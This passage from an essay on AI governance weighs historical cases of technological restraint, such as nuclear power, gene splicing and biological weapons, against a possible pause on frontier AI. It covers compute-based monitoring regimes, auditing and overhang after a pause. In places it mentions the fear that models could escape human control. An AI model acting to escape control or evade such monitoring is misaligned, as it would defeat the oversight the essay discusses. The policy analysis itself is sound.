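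Other differences favor restraint. The most capable models currently come from a few companies, and most of the advanced chips pass through a supply chain that governments can monitor. A country that loses control of an AI system may be the first country it harms, whereas a country could keep hydrogen bombs for decades without the bombs acting against it. Each government therefore has a reason to avoid an accident at home, even if it neither values peace nor trusts the other.

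People have also thought earlier weapons were too decisive to limit. Truman believed he had no choice about the hydrogen bomb, yet thirteen years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test. This suggests that a government may change its first response to a competitor, particularly once both sides have seen what the technology can do, though rivals may not have thirteen years with AI.

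Restraint depends largely on whether governments come to fear, as some AI researchers already do, that the next generation of models could escape anyone's control. That fear would make winning the race much less attractive. Officials who see little danger have every reason to continue, and would use verification mostly to make sure that nobody else gets ahead. A serious accident might change their minds, but the United States and China would have to draw the same lesson from it. An accident in China could just as easily convince Americans to hurry to build a safer system first.

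## How strong the historical evidence is

The table scores the main cases on the six tests for a case of restraint.

| Case | Feasible? | Valuable to whoever held back? | On purpose? | How widely? | How long? | Without restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Yes | Yes | Partly | One country | 35 years between construction starts | A slowdown anyway, probably a smaller one |
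| Nuclear power, Germany and Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two countries | Since 2023 and 1990 | Working plants stay open |
| Gene splicing | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Worldwide | About 7 months | Experiments a little sooner |
| Human cloning | Doubtful | Hardly | Yes | Nearly worldwide | Almost 30 years | Very few births |
| Embryo editing | Yes, but unsafe | Somewhat | Yes | One known breach | Over a decade | More attempts |
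| Mirror bacteria | Not yet | Hardly | Yes | Many countries | Two years | No difference so far |
| Solar geoengineering | Probably | Perhaps later | Yes, for experiments | Widely, but weakening | Decades | More research |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Yes | To governments | Yes | Worldwide | About a year | Vaccines a month sooner at best |
| GM crops | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Most of the EU | Over 25 years | Modest gains for farmers |
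| Supersonic flight over land | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | US civil aircraft | 53 years | Few aircraft, at least at first |
| Biological weapons, US | Yes | Modestly | Yes | Most countries, but not the Soviet Union | 57 years | A larger American arsenal |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No confirmed violation | 31 years | A few thousand weapons |
| Abandoned nuclear weapons programs | Mostly | Varied | Yes | All but nine countries | Decades | More nuclear powers |
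| Frontier AI, 2026 | Yes | Very | Yes | Single companies | Days to weeks | Slightly faster progress |

Several of these scores are debatable, but most corrections would not change the pattern. The technologies that nearly everyone held back from for decades were ones they had little use for, could not yet use safely or did not yet need. When a technology was clearly valuable to those holding back, as with German reactors or frontier AI, the restraint was limited to one country or brief. The abandoned nuclear weapons programs come closest to an exception, because South Korea and Taiwan gave theirs up despite having dangerous enemies.

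The fourteen cases are also not fully independent, because several come from the United States within a few years of each other. The country gave up biological weapons in 1969, banned supersonic flight over land in 1973 and established ethics boards by law in 1974, the same year its biologists paused gene splicing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission started work in 1975. The environmental movement was new at the time, and the Vietnam War had damaged Americans' trust in official experts. If those conditions explain much of the restraint, these cases are weaker evidence about other periods than the same number of independent cases would be.

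### Forgotten projects and missing failures

Maas argues in the Verfassungsblog essay that people undercount cases of restraint, because the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed to stop them are well known, while technologies that nobody built get little attention.

One of Maas's examples is Project Westford, an American plan to protect radio communications with half a billion copper needles in orbit. Few people remember it, which supports the argument. But the United States launched the needles in 1963, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. Astronomers had also protested, so the end of the project might count as restraint or as ordinary obsolescence.

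A reader of Heninger's essay had the opposite complaint, that it named technologies people had stopped but left out those they had tried and failed to stop. Without the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate. Suppose 40 of Maas's 160 or so candidates turned out to be real cases of deliberate restraint. The success rate would be 80% if people had made 50 attempts at restraint, but 10% if they had made 400.

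A list of failed attempts to control a technology would include the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that a transformative technology can briefly make such ambitious proposals politically viable, though most fail.

The early electric car shows that a list of restrained technologies can include one that nobody restrained. Electric, steam and gasoline cars were about equally common in America in 1900. Maas attributes the electric car's decline to drivers seeing gasoline cars as more masculine. A commenter found this deeply implausible and blamed weak batteries, noting that batteries improved about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another replied that nobody can separate the two explanations, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because of their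 shorter range and lack of a hand crank.

Better evidence supports neither side very well. *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) uses data on more than 36,000 models in the American car market from 1895 to 1942. Taalbi and Nielsen explain in Scientific American that electric cars were more expensive, but not relative to their performance, and that by the 1910s they averaged about 90 miles on a charge. The main obstacle was that too few places had electricity. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021) reports the study's estimate that electric cars might have reached 68–79% of the market if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

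That estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of what would have happened under different conditions. But under any of these explanations, nobody decided to hold the electric car back. Like penicillin's slow start, the case is evidence against the idea that a good technology always succeeds, but it should be removed from a list of technologies that societies deliberately restrained.

A few sound cases are enough to show that restraint is possible, so the two biases do little to weaken that claim. But because of them, we can't get the probability that AI will be restrained from any list of cases. The similarities between AI and particular cases matter more to that estimate than the number of cases.

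### Who captures the value

Korzekwa's biggest doubt about his three cases is how large the incentives were. According to AI Impacts' summary, he could not say whether they were closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He added that benefits spread across society do tempt some actors, since governments subsidize solar panels and pay for obesity research.

AI is least like geoengineering, challenge trials and GM crops, because most of their benefits would have gone to people who had no part in the decision. It is more like drug development, and Korzekwa was unsure whether the two would differ in who benefits. A company can patent a drug and keep much of the profit, but it must complete years of trials before selling the drug. These trials are good evidence that regulators can delay a product its maker badly wants to sell. However, governments don't expect a rival's head start in heart medicine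 to threaten their security.

### Profit along the way

Maas thinks unilateral restraint was easier when a technology required a long, uncertain program that produced nothing profitable along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or if the public disliked the idea. Nuclear-powered aircraft fit this description well because governments could cancel them without taking a product away from anyone. Supersonic airliners and geoengineering also needed heavy spending before they could earn or save anything.

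AI was once in a similar position. In the early 1990s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Frontier AI companies now sell each model while they develop the next, so every month of delay costs them income. GM crops are more like today's AI in this respect, because seed companies could sell each new variety. Europe still kept nearly all of them out of its fields.

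### How deeply the technology is embedded

Refusing a new product is easier than removing one that people depend on. Commenters on Grace's essay used this to explain why opponents had slowed GM crops more effectively than fossil fuels, which would be slow and expensive to replace. Gene splicing was even easier to pause because it had no products at the time.

Societies have given up some technologies that were already in wide use. Germany closed working reactors, and Romanian farmers stopped growing GM soybeans, which had covered two thirds of their soybean land. Gan cites the Montreal Protocol, under which nearly every country agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Refrigerators and spray cans had relied on those chemicals, but manufacturers found substitutes.

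AI has become much more embedded since Grace wrote in 2022. A ban on existing models would now resemble a ban on fossil fuels more than the pause on gene splicing. Limiting the next generation of models would disrupt users less, because they could keep the models they have. It would hurt investors far more than users, because investors have already paid for future models.

### How clearly a rule can define the forbidden act

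A limit on flying faster than Mach 1 or on starting construction of a nuclear plant is clear. The ban on biological weapons is much less clear, because whether an experiment violates it often depends on the experiment's purpose. Rules for AI could be clear or unclear, depending on what they limit.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime based on training compute. Owners would have to move large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, and only those centers could receive new chips. Running existing models would remain legal. These rules are fairly close to a speed limit, but the regime would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or helps developers train a model across scattered sites. If someone built a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ran, even on small clusters.

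Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research and having independent auditors check the company's figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for such research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI's abilities as it improves itself, by a year. Auditors can count chips, but they would also have to decide which experiments improve capabilities and which make models safer. That would be difficult for the same reason inspectors struggle to tell defensive germ research from the early stages of a weapons program.

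### Whether one breach is enough

Most of the restraints in the table could survive a violation. He Jiankui's experiment did not lead to a wave of edited babies, and the Soviet biological weapons program lasted about twenty years without causing a global disaster. A few illegal supersonic flights would do little harm beyond annoying some people and breaking some windows.

Mirror bacteria resemble what Korzekwa fears from AI, because a single escaped organism might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Biological weapons would too if they used a germ that spread easily between people. Geoengineering is an intermediate case, because one country could change the climate for everybody, but others would see its aircraft and have time to respond.

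The longer a restraint has to last, the more likely it is that someone will breach it. If the chance of a breach were, hypothetically, 2% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 4% over two years and 64% over fifty. At any constant rate, a short pause is much less likely to be breached than a permanent ban. The survival of a restraint that has been breached, such as the one on biological weapons, is therefore poor evidence that a permanent ban on dangerous AI would work.

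### Heninger's case for muddling along

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger disputes the view of some opponents that a long pause in AI development could work only under a worldwide police state. He points out that someone told in 1978 how few nuclear plants America would build over the next 45 years might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. Instead, regulation stalled one industry while the rest of the economy kept growing. He thinks AI could stall in a similarly undramatic way.

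Heninger argues that the work would not simply move abroad, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and such clusters are hard to rebuild. After an antitrust case broke up the Bell telephone system, the research community at Bell Labs fragmented, and he finds it plausible that some inventions never happened as a result. He says that Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but that these vaccines were less effective. That description fits China's vaccines better than Russia's, whose developers reported more than 90% effectiveness, although critics questioned their data.

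Heninger says effective bans take a concerted effort, and he admits that people can do AI research remotely and copy a finished system easily. Even so, Matthew Barnett, one of the people he argues against, accepted in 2023 that ordinary regulation might pause AI research for 50 years. Barnett, who has since co-written the argument that AI's future is already decided, thought a 1,000-year pause would need something more drastic. Heninger replies that a police state would be no easier to maintain for that long, because an institution lasts only if each new generation is persuaded to keep it.

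The argument about clusters is weaker for AI than for Bell Labs, because China already has its own cluster. One reader also pointed out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, so politicians who restrict AI face stronger opposition than those who restricted nuclear power. A reply at the time was that few policymakers expected AI to transform growth, and that a British government strategy mentioned AI 15 times but nuclear matters 43 times. That reply is less convincing now that an American president compares AI to the industrial revolution.

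Another reader objected that historical analogies can't account for unprecedented change. The reader's example was that within 10 to 20 years, cheap autonomous drones might let governments enforce bans that are impossible today, which would favor restraint, though in an unpleasant way. A version of the objection that is more damaging to Heninger's argument is that AI speeds up its own development. The FAA took about three years to turn its proposal on supersonic flight into a rule, and no manufacturer got much closer to a better airliner in that time. At the rate Anthropic reported in June 2026, the length of task a model can complete would double nine times in three years. So even if the analogy is otherwise sound, institutions that were fast enough for aircraft may be too slow for AI.

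### Does progress catch up after a pause?

A pause gains less time if developers catch up when it ends by using the better chips that accumulated during it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that such an overhang could harm a society that has not adapted to the accumulated progress.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked for past cases in which a technology followed a clear trend, paused, and then grew unusually fast until it returned to the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and better inputs had to drive the recovery. He searched a database of 135 technologies, most with records of cost and production over time, and 21 case studies of technological progress, which together contained several hundred graphs. He also considered technologies that a government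 had banned and later fully legalized.

| Technology | Cause of the pause | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | The Second World War | Two years of very fast progress from 1963, almost back to the trend |
| Optical cables | The next design needed three changes at once | Full return to the trend |
| Particle accelerators | Existing designs reached their limits | Fast growth with new designs |
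| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition, 1920–1933 | Lower consumption than before; no usable data on cost |

Only the land speed record met the main conditions. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and once private buyers could get them, someone put one in a car. A later analysis in the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* covered navies between the world wars, when treaties limited warships. It found apparent overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power.

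Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. His evidence is weaker than the several hundred graphs he draws on might imply, because he does not report how many showed a pause that had an outside cause and later ended. If only a handful did, one or two examples of catch-up would be a substantial share. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 may be another example of catch-up, since the Soviet Union followed it with a burst of tests. More tests are not the same as faster progress in weapons, but the burst suggests that work had continued during the moratorium.

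His explanations are more useful than the count. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely, and the coalition that won a temporary ban is still there when the ban is due to expire. Rules on gene splicing, for instance, remain stricter than before 1974. A ban also discourages investors, who can leave quickly, and researchers, who take longer to return. These effects would make a long pause last beyond its official end, but they would hardly apply to a halt of a few weeks, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

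Heninger also doubts that chips would keep improving at the same rate if one of their main markets shrank. The model in Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. In Gan's scenario, a lab needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. Compute doubles every 6 months, and the speed of research rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every 12. If the lab pauses for the first 12 months while compute keeps growing, it finishes at the month *t* that satisfies

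2^(*t*/12) = 2^(18/12) + 1.

The answer is about 23 months, so the 12-month pause delays the final result by about 5 months. If compute grew half as fast during the pause, the delay would be about 8 months, and if compute stopped growing, it would be the full 12 months. The scenario's inputs are judgments, but the comparison suggests a pause would gain much more time if it also slowed the supply of new chips.
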